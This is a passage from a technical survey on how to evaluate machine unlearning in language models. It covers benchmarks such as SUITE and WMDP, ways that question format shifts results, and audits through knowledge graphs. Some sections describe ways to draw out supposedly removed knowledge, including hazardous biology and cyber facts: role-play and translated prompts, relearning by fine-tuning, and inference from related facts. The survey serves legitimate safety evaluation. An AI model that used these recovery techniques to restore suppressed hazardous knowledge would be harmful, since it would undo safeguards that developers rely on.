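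Jin, Cao and colleagues published RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) in 2024. It was an early benchmark of facts that models already know from pretraining, and it targets 200 famous people. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has 13,131 questions. Without a reference model, a tester has to use the original model's answers as the baseline.

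RESTOR, another benchmark from 2024, uses the original answers differently. It first trains a model on false statements about real people, so that the model gets facts wrong that it used to get right. The baseline is the model's state before this training, and the unlearning method has to restore it. A model that only stops giving the false answers has not fully succeeded.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) criticises RWKU because some of its question types are not tied to specific facts, so a tester can't track a fact across types. The paper's benchmark, SUITE, covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Gemini-3-Pro picked 25 facts about each topic, and the researchers checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact has three kinds of question.

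| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? |
| Reverse | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? |
| Indirect | After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? |

Each question also has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. An LLM grader checks the responses, and a fact counts as known if any response reveals it. The next table shows the share of known facts for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, before and after Peleg and colleagues removed the four topics one after another. They used their own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse.

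| Topic | Direct and indirect: before | After | Reverse: before | After | Any question: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger disaster | 92% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Salem witch trials | 80% | 0% | 96% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Steve Jobs's illness | 52% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Britney Spears's conservatorship | 72% | 12% | 92% | 0% | 92% | 12% |

By the most generous count, the original model produced 95 of the 100 facts, and the unlearned model produced three. Questions in French or Spanish, role-playing prompts and other tricks drew no more facts from the unlearned model.

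The reverse questions overstate the baseline because they all ask for the topic, so the answer hardly changes from one question to the next. A model that knows only that a space shuttle called Challenger broke apart could answer most of the 25 reverse questions about the disaster without knowing the details they mention. The direct and indirect questions are a better measure, and by that measure the original model knew 74 facts.

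Accepting any revealing response also gives the model many chances to guess correctly. If a model has a 2% chance of guessing a fact on each of 30 versions, and the guesses are independent, it will reveal the fact at least once 45% of the time. This rule is better suited to searching for leftover knowledge, where missing a fact is the worse mistake, than to deciding which facts the original model knew.

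### Questions the original model could not answer

Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about a topic. The original model gets 60 right, and the unlearned model gets 12 right. The results could break down as follows.

| | Right after unlearning | Wrong after unlearning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The unlearned model fails on 88 questions, but the original model also failed on 37 of them, so those failures would have occurred even if the unlearning method had done nothing. Of the 60 questions that the original model answered correctly, the unlearned model fails on 51, or 85%. The totals alone don't determine this figure, because the unlearned model's 12 right answers may include questions that the original model got wrong. If all 12 were among the original 60, the loss would be 48 out of 60, or 80%.

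Counting only the failures after unlearning can also make a weak method look as good as a strong one. Another model might answer 15 questions correctly before unlearning and 12 afterwards. It too would fail on 88 questions, but its score would have fallen by only three points.

The 40 questions that the original model got wrong can't show that unlearning removed a fact. Even if the model had stored some of these facts without recalling them, the test couldn't detect their removal. The questions can still serve as a rough check on guessing. If the unlearned model got 15 of them right, the tester would have to find out whether the question format or the grader had changed.

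In SUITE's results, five facts fall into this group by the most generous count and 26 if the reverse questions are left out. Peleg and colleagues also separated individual questions in this way. They had the LLM grader decide which ones the original model could answer, then compared the probability of the right answer before and after unlearning. They express it as the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −log P(right answer | question).

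A probability of 50% gives 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives 4.61, so a higher number means the model is less likely to produce the answer. Peleg and colleagues regard unlearning as successful if the number rises on the forget set and stays the same or falls on the retain set. They plot the values for both groups of questions but don't list them, so the shares of known facts above are their clearest before-and-after figures.

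These probabilities are easier to interpret when the questions are split by whether the original model could answer them. A rise on the questions it could answer may mean that the unlearned model has lost the facts. But if the probability rises just as much on the other questions, the method has probably made the model less likely to give any answer about the topic.

Even a rise limited to known answers could come from refusal alone. JensUn++ trains this Llama model to begin its responses to forget-set questions with "Unfortunately". If the model gives that word a probability of 99.9%, all other openings share the remaining 0.1%, so the NLL of the right answer is at least 6.9 whether or not the weights still store the fact. TOFU's truth ratio is less affected by this problem, because it doesn't change when refusal lowers the probabilities of right and wrong answers by the same factor.

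### Answers that change without unlearning

A model that samples its answers may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose it answers each of 60 questions correctly 80% of the time. If a tester asks them all again, it will get about 12 wrong, and those facts will seem to have disappeared even though nobody changed the model.

Asking eight times and requiring a majority of right answers reduces the problem. The model fails by this rule if it gives four or fewer right answers, which has a probability of

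P(4 or fewer right out of 8) = 5.6%,

assuming that the attempts are independent. Only three or four of the 60 facts would then seem to have disappeared. WikiProfile uses almost the same rule.

Choosing the baseline facts from a single attempt can exaggerate how much a model seems to forget. Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly 90% of the time and another 60 correctly 40% of the time. On one attempt, it should get about 36 of the first group and 24 of the second right. If the tester uses those 60 correctly answered questions as the baseline and asks them again, the unchanged model will get only about 42 right. It will seem to have forgotten about 18 facts, because many of the less reliable answers were right by luck the first time.

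If the tester instead keeps only questions with at least seven right answers out of eight, about 33 of the 40 reliable questions will qualify, along with probably at most one of the others. This baseline is smaller, but nearly all of its questions will pass again if the model hasn't changed. The tester can measure the remaining noise by running the whole test twice on the original model and counting the facts that seem to disappear between runs.

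Another option is to always choose the most probable token, as Maini and colleagues did for their ROUGE scores. The same model then normally gives the same answer every time. But if two answers are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the weights can switch the model from one to the other without removing either fact.

Small test sets add uncertainty. SUITE includes 75 questions, 25 for each of three topics, that are close to a forget topic but outside it, such as what year the Challenger shuttle first flew. The original Llama model got 33 of these right (44.0%), compared with 29 (38.7%) after JensUn++ and 13 (17.3%) after gradient difference, which Maini and colleagues had tried on TOFU. Chance could easily explain the drop of four after JensUn++, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the drop of 20 after gradient difference.

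### Different formats, different verdicts

The question format can change the verdict on an unlearning method far more than sampling noise does. Peleg and colleagues tested this by training models with several unlearning methods on direct questions about the Challenger disaster, without reverse or indirect ones. They then measured the share of the 25 facts that each model still revealed.

| Model | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | Reverse |
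|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% |

RMU appeared to have removed all but one fact when the model was tested with direct questions alone. Adding indirect questions revealed 19 more facts that the model could still produce. Peleg and colleagues found a probable reason when they asked the model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which American company makes the car of that name. The model answered all ten with gibberish. When the word was written with a small "c", its answers were readable, and it correctly named Dodge. RMU seems to have trained the model to produce gibberish when a question contains the capitalised name. The reverse and indirect questions leave the name out, so the model could still answer them.

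When Peleg and colleagues trained the methods on SUITE's full training set, which includes reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep, NPO's score on the reverse questions fell from 92% to 0%, while RMU's fell only to 96%. The choice of training questions therefore explains much of NPO's failure but little of RMU's.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found a similar pattern with RWKU's 200 famous people. They give the example of a model that no longer answers when asked what year Stephen King was born but can still fill in the year in a sentence or pick it from a list. Training a model to refuse questions reduced the probability of the right answer by 58% on ordinary questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent reduced it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple choice.

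Ye and colleagues attribute the multiple-choice results to the tokens the model has to produce. Unlearning may make "1947" less likely after a question about King, but a multiple-choice test only requires a letter such as "A", which the model was never trained to avoid. The format also accounts for part of the difference, because guessing among four options gives the right one a probability of 25%. If the right answer starts at 80% and the model loses the fact completely, that probability falls by 69% on multiple choice but can fall by nearly 100% on an open question. A fall of 5% is still much too small to indicate that the fact is gone.

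The difference can also go the other way. Fan and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on WMDP, the set of questions about hazardous knowledge, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Multiple-choice accuracy was 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the models wrote their own answers, the share of responses that implied the right answer was 70% for the original model, 2% after NPO and 16% after RMU. The written answers suggested that the RMU model still had some knowledge that the multiple-choice test had not detected.

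The 2% for NPO doesn't show that it removed more, because a model that can no longer write a sensible answer to these questions will fail an open test whether or not it still stores the facts. When asked about a risk of obtaining virus particles, the NPO model wrote "@nate" over and over. It scored 46% on MMLU, the broad exam-style test, compared with 60% for the RMU model. Fan and colleagues found that the scores the NPO model gave to the letters A to D had all dropped to similarly low values.

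RMU's 16% is also hard to interpret on its own, since some questions may be answerable from general knowledge of biology. A reference model would let us count them, but nobody has one for WMDP. The next best comparison is with the original model, using only the questions it could reliably answer in the same format.

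## Testing whether facts were removed or hidden: retraining on other facts

Without a reference model, a tester can still learn something about what an unlearned model stores by retraining it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues did this with invented biographies, retraining a model on the facts about half of the people to see whether it had kept the facts about the other half. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) used the same approach to judge unlearning. Suppose a model has unlearned the years of hundreds of events. The tester retrains it on most of the answers, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and then asks about the others, such as when the arcade game Pac-Man came out. Nobody can work out one year from the other, so if the model gets most of the remaining years right, its weights must have kept them.

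Retraining on some facts can bring back others because many unlearning methods seem to teach a model a general behavior, such as avoiding the right answer to any question like those in the forget set. Retraining on some of the facts undoes that behavior for the rest too. Earlier studies measured how quickly a model relearned the forget set itself. Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no clear baseline, since a model that never had the facts would also learn them from the retraining. Testing on facts left out of the retraining avoids this problem.

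### What full removal would mean

Deeb and Roger define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and a developer there trains a model and makes it unlearn the year in exactly the same way. If unlearning removes the fact completely, nobody can tell from the final weights which world the model comes from. In symbols,

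I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. The two models need not be identical, because training involves chance, but the differences must have nothing to do with the answer.

If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit of information. Someone who could name the right year 90% of the time by examining the weights would have to get at least 0.53 bits from them, while someone who could do no better than 50% might be getting none. The definition makes sense only for answers that are practically impossible to guess, since any model that knows roughly what the organisation does can rule out 1648.

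Nobody can calculate this quantity for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in. High accuracy shows that the weights contain information about the answers. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that they don't, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some facts would leave the others hidden.

### Four sets of facts and three ways to unlearn them

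| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their years | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam-style questions from many subjects | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | Fine-tuning |

The test works only if learning some of the facts doesn't help with the rest. Deeb and Roger sorted the MMLU subjects into ten categories with little overlap, and used four for retraining, one for testing and five as the retain set. They cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 by removing those that tested a skill or resembled another question.

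Each dataset has five parts of 157 facts. Four parts (628 facts) make up T, the facts for retraining, and the fifth is V, the facts for testing. The model unlearns both T and V. Deeb and Roger ran the test twice with different choices of V and averaged the results. They used plain sentences that GPT-4o wrote from the questions for unlearning, and four-option questions for retraining and testing.

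They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Random incorrect answer trains the model on sentences that state wrong options, such as that Juan Carlos became king in 1971. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) comes from the team that created WMDP.

RMU works on the model's internal states instead of its answers. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe it as two squared distances at a chosen layer. Training makes their weighted sum as small as possible:

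loss = ‖h − c·u‖² on forget texts + α × ‖h − h₀‖² on retain texts.

Here h is the model's internal state for a token, h₀ is the original model's state for the same token, and u is a fixed random direction. The number c sets how far along that direction the target lies, and α sets how much weight the retain texts get. The first term pulls the states for all forget texts towards the same meaningless target, so the later layers receive little useful information. This may explain why the RMU model in the SUITE experiments wrote gibberish when given the name "Challenger". The second term keeps the states for the retain texts close to their original values. The formula doesn't require the fact to be removed from the weights that store it.

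Deeb and Roger adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

### The recovery rate

They summarise the outcome as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining.

The original model gets the same retraining because training on 628 four-option questions may improve a model's answers to other four-option questions. If only the unlearned model were retrained, it could seem to recover more than it had lost.

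Suppose the original model scores 80% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 70%. The recovery rate is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. A model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, so full removal gives a rate of 0.25/0.80, or 0.31, rather than zero. Subtracting the chance level from both scores gives (70 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 0.82, which is closer to the share of knowledge that came back. The uncorrected rate for full removal also depends on the original model's score. If the original scores 50%, full removal gives 0.25/0.50, or 0.50, so the same rate can mean different things on different datasets.

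For the three sets of pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original's score. Correcting for chance therefore doesn't change the conclusion that most of the facts had stayed in the weights.

The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the result. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the years. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful retraining difficult. When they tried more learning rates and training lengths than usual, retraining raised the model's accuracy as high as they could get the original model's.

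The published scores may be slightly too high because Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, checked the model after each of six passes through T, and reported the best accuracy on V. Chance could also raise or lower a score by up to about 5.5 points. Both effects are small compared with the gap between 53% and guessing.

### Pretrained facts and facts taught later

For the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answer had rates below 35%. Since the original model can't score more than 100%, the models unlearned with these two methods must have scored below 35% after retraining. A Llama model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so by this measure the two methods came close to full removal.

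Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset of this kind. Later studies also find a difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) reports that basic unlearning methods seem to work better on fine-tuned facts, while methods designed to edit single facts work better on pretrained ones. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that process images and text. During unlearning, performance collapsed much faster on the invented ones, which the models had learned through fine-tuning.

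Retraining can bring back late-learned facts if the model has kept them. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger taught Llama the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the layers that had learned them unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining. The low recovery rates for fine-tuned birthdays therefore can't be explained simply by the test failing on late-learned facts.

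Those low rates may not hold elsewhere. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts. The result changed when Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, ran the same test on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. After gradient difference and retraining, accuracy was much higher, at 80.2%. Their unlearning had been weaker, since the model still got 64.9% of the birthdays right before retraining. But even after plain gradient ascent had cut accuracy to 23.5%, retraining brought it back to 87.2%. So facts taught by fine-tuning can also survive unlearning, and a method that does well on them, as in TOFU, still needs a test on pretrained facts.

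### Newer methods

Retraining on other facts has become a common check on new unlearning methods, and *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) lists it among the standard tests of robustness. Some recent methods do far better on it than the three that Deeb and Roger tried. The table shows accuracy on the Years dataset. The first results are from Guo and colleagues, and the rest are from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B.

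| Study | Method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Gradient difference | 63.2% | 25.9% | 68.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | RMU | 63.2% | 24.2% | 68.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | KUnBR | 63.2% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | RMU with CIR | 68.4% | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | RMU with CIR and MCU | 68.4% | 31.7% | 33.7% |
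| Xiao and colleagues | MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The original models in the table had no retraining, which probably explains how two of the unlearned models ended up above 63.2%.

KUnBR is Guo and colleagues' own unlearning method. They argue that ordinary unlearning changes a few layers, which then hide the knowledge stored in the others. KUnBR finds the groups of layers that react most strongly to the forget set. It places each group in a frozen copy of the original model and continues unlearning there, so that no other layer can learn to hide the knowledge. KUnBR was less successful on hazardous knowledge, where accuracy rose from 29.2% to 38.8% after retraining.

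Guo and colleagues report recovery as the rise in accuracy instead of a ratio, and this measure can favour a method that removes little. A Zephyr model with 7 billion weights scored 54.7% on MMLU before unlearning. Retraining raised its accuracy from 47.8% to 54.8% after RMU and from 19.1% to 34.4% after KUnBR. The rise was smaller for RMU, 7 points compared with 15, only because RMU had removed so little.

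CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) is based on a different explanation of why facts return. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) points out that a model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris because it no longer understands the word "capital" as well. In the paper's measurements, unlearning this fact also unlearned the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. Retraining on other capitals would then restore the model's understanding of "capital", and with it the fact about Paris. CIR avoids this damage by removing patterns common to many texts from the calculation of each update, which leaves mainly what is specific to the fact.

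Sondej and Yang also found that the damage predicted how much retraining could recover. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded the lowest accuracy each model reached before its retain-set loss rose by 0.1%. Retraining restored accuracy at most to about that level, so it could reverse only the unlearning that came after that point. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and it may not apply to other models.

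Xiao and colleagues added MCU (minor component unlearning), which steers the changes away from the directions in which internal states vary most between texts. They argue that retraining quickly reverses changes along those directions. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses is approximately

1 − e^(−cσ²n),

where σ² is how much the states vary along the direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ²n is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

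The best results in the table are close to guessing. The model with MLP breaking, which disrupts the outputs of the layers thought to hold most facts, still scored 63.8% on MMLU, down from 65.1%. But the formula describes how hard a change is to undo, not whether the fact is gone, so a method could in principle pass by hiding facts in directions that retraining hardly affects. Xiao and colleagues leave one obvious check, rounding off the weights, to future work.

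Other methods are designed so that unlearning lasts when customers retrain the model for harmless purposes. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its method, ILU, withstands training on new tasks better than RMU does.

### Can retraining teach the missing answers?

Feng and colleagues, who showed that a string of tokens can supply a model with answers, object to retraining on similar grounds. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not already have known about these authors, yet its accuracy on questions left out of the training improved significantly. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that it had kept the facts.

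The model may have learned how the right options tended to differ from the wrong ones, or how to answer in this format. Questions about the same author may also have given hints to each other's answers, as with the probes trained on TOFU.

Deeb and Roger answer this objection by using independent facts, and with the birthdays they could check that this worked. A birth year picked at random has no connection to the others, and the model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining. Chance is 25%, and part of the difference may come from reporting the best of several settings.

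Nobody has a Llama model that never learned the pretrained facts, so their independence is a judgement. The original model in the denominator of the recovery rate can't serve as this missing control, because it only shows what retraining does for a model that has the facts. Suppose the facts in T gave enough hints for a model that lacks the facts in V to reach 40% on V. With the original at 80%, full removal would then give a recovery rate of 0.50 instead of 0.31, and the tester couldn't tell from the ratio that hints had raised it.

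Xiao and colleagues' results supply some of the missing evidence that training on T doesn't teach a model the answers to V. If it did, every model trained on T should do well on V. Yet after training on T, one of their models scored 30.9% on Years, while the RMU model scored 64.3%. Unlearning may also have made the first model worse at learning from hints, but its score on MMLU barely changed, which makes that less likely.

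Very small amounts of retraining can also restore accuracy. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which training an RMU model on five examples from the retain set raised its score on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original's 64.4%. Doshi and Stickland retrained a Llama model on ordinary web text, and its score rose from 10.8% after RMU to 72.0%, slightly above the original's 71.0%. (A score as low as 10.8% means that the model often failed to choose an option.) In most of their tests on a related biology dataset, 100 training steps restored accuracy completely. Web text may state some of the answers, but so few steps are unlikely to include enough of them to explain the recovery.

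In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), retraining on placeholder text in garbled Latin brought back answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as retraining on descriptions of the characters did, even though the placeholder text contains nothing about Harry Potter.

Accuracy on the forget set may also rise because retraining repairs a damaged model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr model whose general accuracy collapsed to 26.3% under gradient ascent. Retraining raised its general accuracy to 54.5% and its accuracy on the forget set by 16.5 points. The study attributes the forget-set gain to repair of the model rather than the return of the targeted knowledge. If the held-out answers were impossible to guess, a repaired model could give them only if its weights still stored them. If general knowledge helps with the questions,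 some of the gain could come from better guessing.

Researchers who can train a model from scratch can use a model that never learned the facts as a control. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) retrained models directly on a mixture of forget and retain data. The RMU model took 50 steps to reach the loss of a model trained on everything, while a model pretrained with the forget data filtered out took 350. This comparison provides the baseline for relearning speed that Deeb and Roger said was missing.

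### When the format changes the verdict

Feng and colleagues also object that the test's result can depend on the format of the retraining data. They took one model that had unlearned hazardous biology from multiple-choice questions (with NPO) and another that had unlearned it from long texts (with RMU), then retrained each on the retain set in both formats. Retraining usually needed fewer examples when its format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who used the other format and stopped early might therefore overestimate how much the method had removed.

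The results also depended on how multiple-choice answers were scored. A tester can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D after the question and its options, or of the four answers written out in full. Retraining tended to bring the unlearned models back to the original's accuracy when the letters were compared, but not when the full answers were, and this difference was especially clear for NPO.

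Deeb and Roger's design deals with part of this objection. They unlearned from plain sentences and retrained on questions, and the facts still came back. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original model after the same retraining and on the same questions, so a change of format can't explain a difference between the two scores. But both scores come from four-option questions, so a recovery rate of 88% shows that the model can pick the right option, not that it can write the answer. Picking the right option is still enough to prove that the weights carry information about a fact that can't be guessed.

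The form of the retraining sentences can matter more than their subject. *BLUR* (2025) found that retraining brought back more of the unlearned facts when the text was closer to the unlearned topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result from each, most of the closer text's advantage disappeared.

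They then made a model forget ten of TOFU's authors and tried to recover the authors' full names by retraining it. One retraining set contained other questions about these authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, worded almost the same as the target questions. Retraining on the second set consistently recovered more names. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered no names, while the second recovered them within a few updates.

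This helps explain why Deeb and Roger's test works so well on methods such as RMU, since T and V have the same form. It also suggests a simple defence: paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that this reduced recovery. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found a related weakness without retraining. Methods such as gradient ascent and NPO suppressed only the phrasings used in training, and models that matched a reference model on those phrasings often still favoured the right answers to paraphrases.

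Feng and colleagues draw two principles from their results. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. They suggest that testers state a limit on how much an attack may add. A simple count of bits would make Deeb and Roger's test look worse than it is. The right answers to the 628 four-option questions in T amount to 1,256 bits, four times the 314 bits needed to answer the 157 questions in V. However, the split is random, so if the answers are independent, those in T carry no information about those in V. Choosing the best of 36 combinations of learning rate and training length does depend on V, but this choice can carry only about five bits.

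The second principle, downstream task awareness, is that a test should reflect how people will use the model. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting how much a model reveals in each format. For the retraining test, that would mean also asking the questions in V as open questions, and doing the same with the original model after the same retraining.

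## Facts that can be inferred from other facts: audits with knowledge graphs

Deeb and Roger chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Most knowledge is more connected. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Ana Reis, an invented novelist, is a citizen of Portugal. The model no longer gives her citizenship, however the question is worded. But it can still state that she was born in Porto and that Porto is in Portugal, so anyone who asks for those two facts can make a good guess at her citizenship.

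It follows with certainty that Reis was born in Portugal. Her Portuguese citizenship is only probable, because her parents may have been foreigners or she may have changed citizenship later. If the model also contains the fact that she sat in the Portuguese parliament, her citizenship becomes nearly certain.

Testing only the target question misses leaks through related facts. Adding paraphrases and reverse questions doesn't help, because they all test the same triple. That triple may be gone from the weights while the fact can still be inferred from other triples that the developer never tried to remove. For example, the World Health Organization's founding year can be inferred from the year it celebrated its 50th anniversary. Under Deeb and Roger's definition of full removal, a model that still knows the anniversary year has not fully lost the founding year, but Deeb and Roger did not test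 for clues of this kind in their experiments.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (a main title Reisizadeh and colleagues later reused for their work on probes), Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that can be inferred from other facts. Wei and Niu's examples of inferences range from certain to merely plausible.

| What the model still knows | What someone can infer | How surely |
|---|---|---|
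| A's spouse is B | B's spouse is A | Certain |
| A's nationality | A's citizenship | High probability |
| A's employer is in city C | A lives in C | High probability |
| A studied at a university in country C | A was a legal resident of C | Moderate probability |
| A works in a country with official language D | A speaks D | Varies by country |

### Deep unlearning in invented families

An earlier study, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), covers only inferences that follow from fixed rules. In its example, a model must unlearn that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, the unlearned fact can still be inferred using a rule about families.

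Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts it lost, and R the rules. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. The model has deeply unlearned the target k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

Here the model must lose the target and at least one of the two supporting facts, so there are two minimal sets of facts to remove. Wu and colleagues measure a method's recall as the share of a minimal set that it removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. They also measure accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model kept.

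Recall below 100% can be misleading. A method that removes only the fact about Camila's child gets 50%, although anyone can still deduce that fact from the ones that remain. If three separate pairs of facts each implied the target, a minimal set would contain four facts, the target and one from each pair. A method that removed the target and broke two of the pairs would get 75%, but anyone could still deduce the target from the third pair.

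The researchers first considered real knowledge graphs but found them too noisy and incomplete. Sometimes a graph listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. It was also hard to find prompts that reliably showed whether a model knew a fact. They therefore invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules.

Four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, were tested on four models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods could remove a single target fact without much other damage. In deep unlearning, they either had low recall or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. In a knowledge base this size, 20% is about 140 facts. Results were better on the larger models.

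Even these rules do not always hold. Xavier's son, for example, could be Camila's stepson. Another published rule, read literally, implies that a woman's husband is her parents' child. Such rules are harmless in an invented family, where the researchers decide which facts follow from which, but an audit of real people would need to allow for exceptions.

### Searching a real graph for clues

Wei, Niu and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with an LLM judge and used real facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph with more than a million triples drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They chose 200 target facts that instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each knew.

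For each target, the search starts from the subject and moves towards the object. It takes nearby entities from YAGO, asks the model whether each possible relation holds, and continues from the entities that the model links to the subject. It keeps only chains of up to three facts that reach the object, and these chains form the supporting subgraph. The researchers build one subgraph for the original model and another for the unlearned model.

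The model answers each question with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". After adjusting the probabilities so that they match how often the model is right, the researchers calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fact enters the subgraph if "Yes" is the most probable answer and H is at most 1. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, which isn't quite the same as how probable "Yes" is. A fact with 55% on "Yes" and 45% on "No" is included because H is 0.99, while a fact with 70% on "Yes" and 15% on each of the other two answers is excluded because H is 1.18.

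OpenAI's o4-mini then reads the subgraph, including the entropies, and rates from 0 to 5 how well it supports the target. A rating of 3 or more means that someone could reasonably infer the fact. The instructions tell the judge to treat every triple as true and to use no outside knowledge. The effectiveness score is the average of

(rating before unlearning − rating after) / rating before.

A target that drops from 5 to 2 therefore scores 0.6. For comparison, the researchers also calculated a score by showing the judge only the target triple and its entropy.

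They tested gradient ascent, training on random labels, NPO, NegGrad+ (a form of gradient difference) and SCRUB, which pushes the model away from the original's predictions on the forget set and towards them elsewhere. Each method used either sentences or questions as training data, and updated either all the weights or only a small set of added ones. The table shows five of the 40 combinations. The last column gives the share of answers about other nearby facts that stayed the same.

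| Model and method | Trained on | Score, target alone | Score with related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO (added weights) | Sentences | 0.18 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Llama, NPO (added weights) | Questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Llama, SCRUB (all weights) | Questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Qwen, NegGrad+ (all weights) | Sentences | 0.70 | 0.53 | 85% |
| Qwen, SCRUB (all weights) | Questions | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61% |

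Counting related facts lowered the score in all 40 combinations. Wei, Niu and colleagues emphasise the relative falls, which were at least 20% in most cases and above 30% in more than half. Some of these are large only because the method had barely worked before, as when a score fell from 0.027 to 0.007. In absolute terms, the median fall was about 0.08 and the largest was 0.30. No method that left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged scored above 0.59 once related facts counted.

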